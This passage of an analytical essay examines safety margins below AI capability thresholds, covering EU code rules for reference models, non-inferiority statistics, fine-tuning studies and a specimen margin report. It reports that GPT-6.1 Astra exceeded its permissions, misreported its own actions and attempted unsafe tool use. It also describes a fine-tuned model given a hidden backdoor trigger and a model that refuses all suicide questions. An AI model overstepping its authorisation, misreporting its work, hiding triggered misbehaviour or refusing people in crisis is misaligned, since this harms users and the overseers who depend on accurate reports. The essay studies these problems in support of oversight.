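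The main objection to fixed buffers, based on Anthropic's experience, is that nobody yet knows how large a buffer should be. A badly chosen number can give false reassurance, especially if it measures general capability and the danger lies in a narrow field. Mythos Preview's hacking ability, for example, was about seven months ahead of its trend. Supporters of fixed buffers can reply that an unstated buffer might be just as wrong, and that publishing one at least lets others find the mistake. This is a good reply as long as the developer publishes its reasons and has to explain any change. It is most convincing for the interval between tests, which a developer can keep to without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

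Reasoned judgement can use evidence that a fixed rule would ignore. Claude Opus 4 was past the level on one test and well short of it on another, and a formula would have had to give each test a weight that nobody could justify. People who know how each test can fail may interpret such results better than a formula would. Preset tests can also miss new dangers, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for abandoning them.

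The people judging a model usually work for the company that wants to release it, which creates a conflict of interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks that such overall assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He adds that the main companies' decisions have seemed reasonable so far. The usual remedy is outside review, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

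Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to arrange a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons development, and the public version of the report omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their comments. This is a real check on the company's reasoning, but reviewers can test a claim that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold only if Anthropic tells them what distance it means.

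Acting as if a model has crossed the threshold requires the least knowledge. If a missed crossing would do far more harm than needless safeguards, the developer doesn't have to settle whether the probability of a crossing is 5% or 40%, or wait for a better test. In the case of Astra, OpenAI was right to tighten security while it was still uncertain.

Besides requiring more safeguards, treating a model as past the threshold leaves the developer with less reason to keep measuring. The public then can't tell whether it is remotely possible or nearly certain that the model has crossed the threshold. The follow-up assessment in version 2.0 partly addresses this problem. While Anthropic upgraded its safeguards, it also had to measure the model's margin below the next threshold and show that it was large enough.

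That answer works only while stronger safeguards are available. In 2024, Anthropic promised to restrict a model's use and further training if it could not put the required safeguards or equivalent temporary measures in place. By 2026, it no longer committed to meeting its highest standards alone, because it feared that less careful competitors would set the pace. It would delay for as long as needed only in certain cases, such as when it had a clear lead. Precaution is fairly easy when the safeguards are ready, but without them it can mean stopping work on the model. A developer without safeguards ready therefore has a strong reason to measure the margin accurately, but is just as strongly tempted to interpret it generously.

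## Whether an earlier version's margin can cover a later version

Accurate measurement is slow. The laboratory trial with 153 novices ran for eight weeks, and a developer may release several new versions of a model before such a trial produces results. The developer could avoid much of this work if the assessment of an earlier version still applied. The argument is that the earlier model was acceptably safe and the new model is no more dangerous, so the new model is acceptably safe too. The reasoning is valid, but the main difficulty is showing that the new model is no more dangerous.

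### The EU's conditions

The EU's code of practice turns this argument into a rule. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the rule in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers apply it to one risk at a time, so the earlier verdict on biological weapons might apply to a new model even if the one on hacking does not.

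The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". It must have passed the full risk assessment, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must have received the report. A model that was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025 doesn't need this assessment. In either case, the developer must know the model well, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable.

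The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

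The developer must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model, but the code doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

The copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is worded slightly differently and specifies that the benchmarks must cover both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk. A small model trained heavily on biology, for example, could score below the reference on general benchmarks and above it on virology. However, this copy's list of differences to check omits tools and other features of how people can use the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, keeps differences in deployment on the list. A careful developer would follow the stricter wording on both points.

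*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) explains that the rule is meant to spare developers repeated work. For example, if Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus, the strongest, is safe, it should have little extra to do for the other two, as long as they have similar safeguards. For a qualifying model, the developer doesn't need an independent outside evaluation of that risk or a published summary of its report. It still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office, but the public may see very little of the evidence.

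If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. Time horizons that double every 89 days would double twice in that period. A serious incident involving the reference model could require the developer to revise its report on the new model sooner.

Under this rule, the new model inherits a verdict that the risk is acceptable, not a margin below a capability threshold. Claude Opus 4 was on the market before July 2025, so it could in principle serve as a reference. But Anthropic had released it with stricter safeguards because it might have crossed a threshold, so any model that inherited its verdict would depend on those safeguards too.

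### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the reference model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the new model solves 50 of another 100. If the two models were equally capable, a rise at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise is more than 21 percentage points.

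A developer that wants the reassuring result of no significant difference can make it more likely by testing on fewer tasks. If the new model's true success rate is 10 percentage points higher, a comparison with 100 tasks per model will show no significant difference about six times in ten. With 20 tasks per model, this will happen more than eight times in ten.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The name comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a stated amount. For a dangerous ability, "worse" means more capable. The developer first chooses δ, the largest rise it will accept, and assumes that the true rise is at least that large. It can reject this assumption only if the upper bound on the rise is below δ. If p₀ is the reference model's success rate and p₁ the new model's, each measured on n independent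 tasks, the approximate 95% bound is

(p₁ − p₀) + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

If each version solves 40 of 100 tasks, the observed rise is zero, but the upper bound on the rise is 11.4 points. The developer can claim non-inferiority only if it decided beforehand to accept a rise of more than 11.4 points. Testing less no longer helps the developer, because using fewer tasks makes the bound higher.

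Giving both versions the same tasks usually narrows the bound, because only tasks on which their results differ add uncertainty. Suppose each version solves 40 of the same 100 tasks, including 35 that both solve. Each then solves five tasks that the other fails, so ten results differ. The standard error is √10/100, or 3.2 points, and the bound falls to 5.2 points. If the successes overlapped only as much as expected by chance, 48 results would differ and the bound would be 11.4 points again.

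A "negligible" margin of error therefore requires many tasks, and few tests of dangerous abilities have enough. If the developer took "negligible" to mean two percentage points, and the two versions got different results on one task in ten, it would need about 680 tasks if both versions were given the same ones. If they were given different tasks, it would need about 3,250 for each version.

The code requires that the new model score no higher than the reference model on any benchmark. This requirement needs some allowance for error, because an identical copy of the reference model would score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance.

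Equal scores can also mislead when the test is too easy. If both versions solve 98 of 100 tasks, the formula gives a bound of about 3 points, which looks much more precise than 11.4. But the new version could be far better at harder tasks that the test doesn't include.

### From a comparison to a margin

When the threshold lies on the same scale as the benchmark, the developer can test the new model and subtract the upper confidence bound on its score from the threshold, without using the earlier model. An earlier assessment is useful only if it included evidence that would be slow or expensive to collect again, such as a laboratory trial or a red-team exercise. The developer then uses a cheaper benchmark to argue that the old evidence still applies.

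Suppose the reference model had a bounded margin of 15 points in a human trial. Let D be the upper bound on the new model's rise on the cheap benchmark, and suppose that each point on the benchmark adds at most k points to the result of the trial. The inherited margin is then 15 − kD:

| | D = 11.4 (separate tasks) | D = 5.2 (shared tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 3.6 points | 9.8 points |
| k = 2 | −7.8 points | 4.6 points |

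The confidence level also falls. If the original margin and D are each 95% bounds, we can be sure only that both hold at least 90% of the time.

The value of k is the weakest part of this calculation. In the trial with novices, models that scored high on virology questions did not produce a comparable gain in the laboratory. A later model with the same score on those questions might be better at noticing a novice's mistakes, which the score would not show. A developer without evidence about k can report that two models have similar benchmark scores, but it can't convert that similarity into a margin.

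### How small allowances accumulate

Suppose the original model's true success rate is 40% and the developer allows a rise of 11 points at each comparison. The highest true rate that the rule allows then depends on which model the developer uses as the reference:

| Version | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 40% |
| First successor | 51% | 51% |
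| Second successor | 62% | 51% |
| Third successor | 73% | 51% |
| Fourth successor | 84% | 51% |
| Fifth successor | 95% | 51% |

With a threshold at 60%, the second successor could already have crossed it, although the developer accepted only small changes.

These figures are limits, and five rises of 11 points are very unlikely to go unnoticed, because a version whose true success rate has risen by 11 points passes the non-inferiority test only 5% of the time. Smaller rises are more likely to be missed. With 100 shared tasks, about ten of which give different results for the two versions, a version that is truly 3 points better than its predecessor passes about 81% of the time. Five such versions in a row would raise the true success rate from 40% to 55%, and if the developer uses fresh tasks for each comparison, all five would pass about 35% of the time. Compared directly with the original,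 the fifth version would pass only about 1% of the time.

A developer that looks only for statistically significant differences does even worse. With 100 separate tasks per model, it would miss all of five successive 5-point rises, a total of 25 points, more than a third of the time.

A fixed reference prevents the allowances from adding up, but any error in its score affects every later comparison. If the reference's true success rate is 35% and it scored 40% by luck, each successor is allowed five extra points. The developer can reduce this risk by testing the reference on more tasks than its successors. With 1,000 tasks for the reference and 100 for the new version, the bound in the earlier example falls from 11.4 points to 8.5.

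The EU code seems to prevent most chains of comparisons, because a model assessed since the code's publication can serve as a reference only after completing the full process. However, Samwald and colleagues don't make clear whether a model has completed that process if it skipped outside evaluation, which the code allows for a similarly safe model. If it has, a developer could use it as the reference for the next version, and the drift could begin. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new version directly with a model that was assessed without exemptions.

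### The same drift in drugs and medical devices

Researchers often use non-inferiority trials when an effective drug already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Suppose an infection clears up in 50% of patients without treatment and in 80% of those who take the original drug. If each new drug may be up to 10 points worse than the one before, the third successor could be no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this biocreep. To limit it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises researchers to work out how much of the comparison drug's benefit over placebo they can rely on, and to let the new drug lose only part of that benefit.

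The drift may be uncommon. In 2010, Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of such trials and found that biocreep was rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next, as an antibiotic's can when bacteria become resistant.

AI developers have less reason to be reassured. What a reference model can do in practice changes whenever someone finds a better scaffold, so the exception in the simulations is the normal case for AI. AI companies also try to make each version more capable, whereas drug companies don't try to make each product slightly worse. Small changes in an AI model's ability will therefore mostly be increases.

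Drug trials also show how poor testing can make unequal drugs look equal. If many patients in both groups forget to take their pills, the two drugs will have similar results even if one is much better. Similarly, weak elicitation, which draws out only part of each AI model's ability, can give two models low scores and hide the difference between them.

US medical device regulation is a closer parallel to the EU code. Through the 510(k) process, a company can get many medium-risk devices onto the market, usually without a clinical trial, by showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may have reached the market the same way, and the chain can go back to products that were sold before the 1976 device law and never had to pass a modern review. The EU code similarly accepts models released before July 2025 as references without a full assessment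 under its rules.

One such chain ended in the ASR XL, an all-metal hip replacement that its maker, DePuy, recalled in 2010 after data showed that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain in the *New England Journal of Medicine* back through dozens of earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Each comparison in a chain can look reasonable while the last device differs greatly from the first. A device can also combine existing features from several predecessors in a new way.

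In the United States, recalling a device doesn't by itself cancel the clearance of later devices that relied on it. The EU code is stricter. Every model that depends on a failed reference needs a new reference or a full assessment within six months. This rule works only if developers record which models depend on which references.

### What further training, tools and use can change

The comparisons so far measure danger by a score on an ability test. A new version can match the old version's score and still behave differently, because developers often fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples.

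Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the developer only wants to make the model more helpful. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, which largely removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They also fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model from Meta on ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of dangerous requests it answered harmfully rose from under 1% to about 16%.

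In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The researchers also trained a version that behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have judged it equal to the original.

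These experiments used training data chosen to reveal the effect, and the second study used a selected set of questions, so the percentages don't predict how often an ordinary update will go wrong. But the results show that a developer can't assume safeguards have survived fine-tuning just because the training data looked harmless or had a narrow purpose.

Fine-tuning can also change ability, as OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 did, so a developer can't treat an update as safe simply because it started from the same weights. Under Commission guidelines quoted by METR, everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. Samwald and colleagues, however, define a model as a single version when comparing models.

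New tools or a larger computing budget can make a model more dangerous without further training, as larger budgets did in AISI's hacking tests. Tools can also turn a wrong answer into a harmful action. For example, a model with access to the user's computer can delete the wrong file instead of just recommending that the user delete it. The EU code lists further training, new tools and larger computing budgets among the changes that can require a developer to update its report. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

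Wider use increases the harm even if the model and its tools stay the same. An agent that causes one serious failure per million tasks will cause about one a day if it handles a million tasks a day, and about 20 a day if it handles 20 million. An assessment based on the lower usage would then understate the risk.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new version was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI shelved the release on 28 September because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it).

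The new model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

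The improvement and the decline may be connected. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely than before to give up when a task became hard. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also keep trying when the obstacle is a deliberate limit. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that this balance was difficult to get right. OpenAI had not yet established the cause, so the connection is only a plausible explanation.

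This case concerns failure thresholds more than capability thresholds. OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical level for cyber capability, so there was no margin below that level to cover the next version. The judgement that GPT-6 behaved well enough for release might have carried over to GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's own tests showed that it didn't. The EU code would not have allowed OpenAI to rely on that judgement either, because the new model was more capable and OpenAI knew that the model's tendencies had changed for the worse.

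The news reports rely largely on the *Wall Street Journal*'s account and give no failure rates, so we can't tell whether the decline was large or whether GPT-6 Astra had been close to the limit. One case also doesn't show how often behaviour gets worse between versions. But it is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a small change in version number means a small change in behaviour, and it shows that testing the new version directly can catch the problem before release.

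A developer needs a much larger test to compare failure rates than to compare abilities. Suppose the old and new versions each exceed their permissions ten times in 10,000 tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio of their true rates is 2.3, so the new version could fail more than twice as often as the old one. If each version instead completed 100 tasks without a failure, its true rate could be as high as 3%, and the comparison would provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

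Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for future versions of GPT-6. If that training succeeds, OpenAI will need new evidence about the resulting model's safety, because neither GPT-6.1's failed tests nor GPT-6's release can prove whether it is safe.

### When the earlier assessment still applies

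Inheritance is most convincing for a weaker model from the same family, the case Campos describes. If the stronger model can't give a novice significant help with a weapon, a smaller one trained on similar data probably can't either. The developer still has to check the specific ability, because the smaller model may have had extra training in biology or hacking.

Cost can undermine this argument. Suppose the stronger model has a 1% chance of succeeding at an attack and costs $10 per attempt, while the weaker one has a 0.3% chance and costs $1. If attempts are independent, an attacker with $500 has about a 39% chance of at least one success with the stronger model and about a 78% chance with the weaker one. Comparing the models at equal cost would reveal the weaker model's advantage, which success rates per attempt would hide.

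A new version can also inherit the margin if it is nearly identical to the earlier one, as when the developer has fixed a software fault or compressed the weights to make the model cheaper to run. If the developer gives both versions the same tasks and few results differ, the bound on any rise in capability will be narrow. The developer should compare the new version with the last fully assessed one and decide in advance how large a rise to allow.

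In both cases, the new version must have the same kinds of users, tools and computing budgets as the reference version, or more restricted ones. So the old assessment doesn't apply if the reference version ran only on the developer's servers and the developer publishes the new version's weights, even if the new version is weaker.

The safeguards must also still work, so the developer has to test them on the new version. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A separate filter on users' requests is less likely to be affected, but it might let through coded requests that the new version can understand and the old one could not.

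If the new model is clearly stronger, these conditions don't hold. The developer can use past progress to forecast how much closer the model might be to the threshold, but it needs a new measurement to find out how much margin is left. It can still reuse part of the earlier assessment. METR's template allows lighter tests for the risks on which a new model is similarly safe and requires a full assessment for the others. If a model has improved only at programming, the developer might therefore keep its earlier conclusion about biological weapons and measure the margin for hacking again.

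## What a margin report should contain

A developer may test a new version from scratch or rely on an earlier assessment. Either way, others can check its conclusion only if it discloses enough detail, at least to a regulator. The EU's code of practice already requires a safety margin, though not necessarily a numerical one.

### What the EU code requires

Measure 4.1 of the code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to decide whether each risk from its model is acceptable and to build a safety margin into that decision. Samwald and colleagues give examples of what the margin should allow for. The model may gain abilities after the assessment, the testers may have drawn out too little of what it can do, similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past, and users may get around the safeguards.

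The developer must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Measure 1.1 adds a forecast of when the developer will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The forecast, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, is in effect a margin in calendar time.

Measure 7.2 applies to the model report, which the developer sends to the AI Office. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer should update the report. For example, a developer might write that its justification fails if anyone gets a success rate above 45% from the model. If a security researcher then published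 a scaffold that raised the model's success rate above 45%, the developer would have to reassess the risk.

The code sets no unit, confidence level or minimum size for the margin. One developer could report a bounded margin of 6 percentage points, and another could write a paragraph on why it considers its margin wide enough. Both could claim to have given "details", but the AI Office could recalculate only the first developer's margin.

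The code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can use other appropriate methods to show that it meets those duties. Samwald and colleagues note that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, including by demanding information and recalling models.

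US state laws require less. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they define and assess their capability thresholds, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, but it doesn't require a safety margin. New York's RAISE Act probably adds little on this point, because its final version was modelled largely on California's law.

### What reporting standards add

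*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a more detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. It has 28 criteria, and a reader can give a model report full, half or no credit on each. Several criteria cover information a reader needs to calculate a margin, including the number of test questions, the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the uncertainty, and the scores that would rule an ability in or out.

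Other criteria concern how the developer reached its conclusion. The developer should disclose whether it decided before the test which scores would determine its conclusion, what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong, and whether anyone involved notably disagreed. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, since a team that gets the results the day before a launch has little chance to act on them.

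A developer could meet all these criteria and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one of the standard's sample texts, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% is strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Suppose the model answers 25 of 48 questions correctly, or 52%. That score meets the rule-out condition, but its 95% upper bound is about 65%, so the bounded margin is −5 points. The developer should apply the condition to the upper bound instead of the score.

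McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer can get full credit for describing a badly flawed test, as long as it discloses enough for readers to find the flaws.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) covers a model's propensity to cause harm rather than specific capabilities, so its advice applies mainly to failure thresholds. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists three priorities from that advice: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human experts, and reporting the uncertainty.

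The results of the check on graders can determine whether there is any margin. Suppose a developer accepts at most nine harmful answers in 10,000, and its AI grader finds eight. If the grader never raises false alarms but catches only 80% of harmful answers, the best estimate of the true number is ten, which is over the limit.

A poorly chosen measure can also produce a misleadingly wide margin. In Anthropic's example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals but fail people in a crisis. Anthropic also warns that a model may handle the first message of a conversation well and respond badly by the fifth, so the failure rate in longer conversations may be higher than the rate measured on single messages.

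The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement science of AI safety "relatively immature". The Forum's most useful contribution to a margin report is its earlier suggestion that results carry an expiry date. STREAM does not require one, although it includes predictions of near-term performance. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, makes elicitation experiments part of the test protocol.

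Developers have often not said what result would change their minds. In June 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for rarely explaining why their models' results, which often seemed strong, indicated safety. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but did not say what result would show they had reached that point.

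The same complaint came up in November 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. In one exercise, teams used the model to write research plans, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have answered with one sentence written before the exercise, such as "a plan rated 6 or higher would count as a crossing".

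### A specimen report

Suppose that the developer whose model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks gives its testers more time and a larger computing budget, and the model then solves 16. The best estimate rises from 30% to 40%. The exact upper bound, calculated as before, rises from about 44% to about 54%, which is above the threshold of 50%. The developer could report the result as follows (the details are invented):

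| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, trained not to refuse for this test |
| Threshold | 50% success on 40 unrelated hacking tasks, taken as significant help to an attacker with basic training and $1,000 per target |
| Basis of the threshold | Eight security specialists agreed on it before the test. Their individual estimates ranged from 40% to 60%. |
| Unit | Percentage points of success rate |
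| Best estimate | 16 of 40 tasks (40%), a margin of 10 points |
| Upper bound | 54% (exact, one-sided, 95%), a bounded margin of −4 points |
| Elicitation | Two engineers worked on the scaffold for three weeks. The model had one attempt per task and up to 50 million tokens. With the earlier scaffold and a smaller budget, it solved 12 tasks. |
| Past accuracy | The developer has not retested its earlier models with newer methods, so it makes no allowance for later gains. |
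| Not covered | Repeated attempts, internet access, and techniques that appear after the test |
| Verdict | The developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and applies the stricter safeguards. |
| Expiry | Three months after the test, or as soon as the model gets further training, new tools or a larger budget |
| What would change the verdict | On 160 new tasks of similar difficulty, with at least the same elicitation, 69 successes or fewer would support a rule-out. A result of 91 or more would show a crossing. |
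| Outside review | An independent evaluator read the tasks and all the transcripts, and agrees with the verdict. |

The best estimate is 10 points below the threshold, but that isn't enough for a rule-out, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 16 or fewer of the 40 tasks about 13% of the time. If the testers had stopped after the first round, the developer would have reported a bounded margin of 6 points and might have released the model without the stricter safeguards. The entry on elicitation includes both results so that readers can see how much the extra work changed the result.

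The developer could also attach a probability to "cannot rule out". If every success rate was equally likely before the test, the chance that the true rate is above 50% is about 0.6% after 12 successes and about 11% after 16. A developer that adds safeguards whenever this chance exceeds 1% would have added them after the second round but not the first. Both figures account only for sampling error.

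The verdict also depends on where the specialists put the threshold. If it belongs at 40%, as the most cautious of them believes, the best estimate is already at the threshold. If it belongs at 60%, the bounded margin is 6 points. Readers who trust one end of the range more can recalculate the margin.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI evaluation what it measured and what claims that supports. The specimen test measured success on 40 practice tasks. Specialists judged how those results relate to "significant help" for an attacker, so readers need to know who made that judgement and when. Recording this would sometimes reveal that the evidence is thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion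 about the model's abilities primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

The proposed retest has 160 tasks because a smaller one would probably be inconclusive. If the true success rate is 40%, the model has about an 80% chance of scoring 69 or lower, which would bring the upper bound below 50%. With only 40 new tasks, it would have to score 14 or lower, which has about a one in three chance of happening. The tasks have to be new because the engineers developed their scaffold on the old ones. If the model scores between 70 and 90, the verdict doesn't change. The developer should also commit to a single retest, since a model at the threshold will eventually get a low score by luck if the developer keeps retesting it.

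The entry on past accuracy addresses Measure 4.1, and few developers could fill it in well today. A developer can build a record by comparing each score it publishes with the best score anyone later gets from the same model. If later work had raised three earlier scores by 3, 6 and 11 points, a cautious developer would subtract the largest increase, 11 points, from its bounded margin, giving −15 instead of −4. The highest passing score on the retest would then fall from 69 to 51.

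A developer can set the expiry date by dividing the bounded margin by the rate at which it expects the model's results to improve. After the first round, the bounded margin was 6 points. If better tools raise an unchanged model's results by 2 points a month, a rule-out based on that margin should expire after three months. The second round leaves no positive margin, so three months is only when the developer promises to update its figures. The safeguards should stay in place after that date until a new test justifies removing them.

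### Whether the numbers are too precise

Critics may object that no AI test is accurate enough to justify a figure such as −4 points. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks don't come from a standard test set, and that an unconstrained user may find approaches the evaluators never tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's specific settings.

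The calculation leaves out some errors, and most of them, such as undiscovered techniques, would bring the model closer to the threshold. A developer should therefore treat a positive bounded margin as necessary for a rule-out but not sufficient. The omitted errors are a much weaker reason to doubt a negative margin. The developer should also round to whole percentage points, because a bound of 54.2% is no more informative than one of 54%.

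Even a rough number can expose a disagreement that a verbal description would hide. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Zvi, METR estimated shortly before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the two figures measure the same thing, a factor of 1.9 leaves a margin of only 0.1, and a factor of 3 is well past the threshold.

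Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Zvi objected. His comparison is imperfect because METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers that model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. He also gives no confidence level for the factor of 3. But the numbers make it clear that the two sides need to settle whether METR's estimate applies to this model and measures what the threshold describes.

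There is no scale yet for some thresholds, such as a model's ability to replace a rare specialist. A developer shouldn't invent a margin for these. It can leave the numerical entries blank and still complete the others, including the one that describes what result would change its verdict.

### Keeping dangerous details private

A full report could help attackers. With a detailed account of the best scaffold, they would know how to get more out of the model, and even reporting a narrow margin might draw their attention to the model. If a developer published its hacking tasks, the tasks could also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

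McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. Similarly, under the EU code, the AI Office receives the whole model report, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

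Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a third arrangement, in which a team from METR gets access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR will publish the results of its own risk assessments.

Very little in the specimen needs to be secret. The counts, bounds, expiry date and verdict reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. The developer might withhold the scaffold's design but could still publish the token budget and the hours of work. If it fears that a thin margin will attract attackers, it can delay the public version until the stricter safeguards are working.

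When a developer withholds details, readers have to trust the independent reviewer, so the reviewer should state exactly what it examined. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that someone only read a summary. The reviewer in the specimen read the tasks and every transcript, which is enough to find a broken task or a model that gave up early.

### Choosing tests that give wide margins

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer tests on which the model does badly. It could add ten extremely hard tasks to the 40 in the specimen. If the model solved none of them, it would score 16 of 50, or 32%, with an upper bound of about 45%. The bounded margin would rise from −4 points to about 5. The developer could then claim a rule-out, even though the model had not changed and every figure was accurate.

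The remedy is to tie each threshold to a particular list of tasks. The specialists chose 50% for the original 40 tasks, and that figure has no meaning for the longer list. If the developer changes the tasks, the specialists have to set the threshold again before they see a score.

A developer that runs several tests could publish only the result with the widest margin, so it should list its tests in advance and publish all the results. It should base its verdict on the test with the narrowest margin, unless it can explain what is wrong with that test.

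Developers can also move the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi considers the new research wording acceptable but worries that the weapons wording is too narrow. He expects any leading developer to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A developer that does this should report the margin under both the old and new thresholds the first time it uses the new one.

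Outside evaluators can check all of this, but they depend on the companies for access. NPR describes this relationship as lopsided, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. The EU code protects evaluators who study models already on the market. A developer generally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk or there is another exceptional need. This rule doesn't help anyone who wants to challenge a margin before the model's release.
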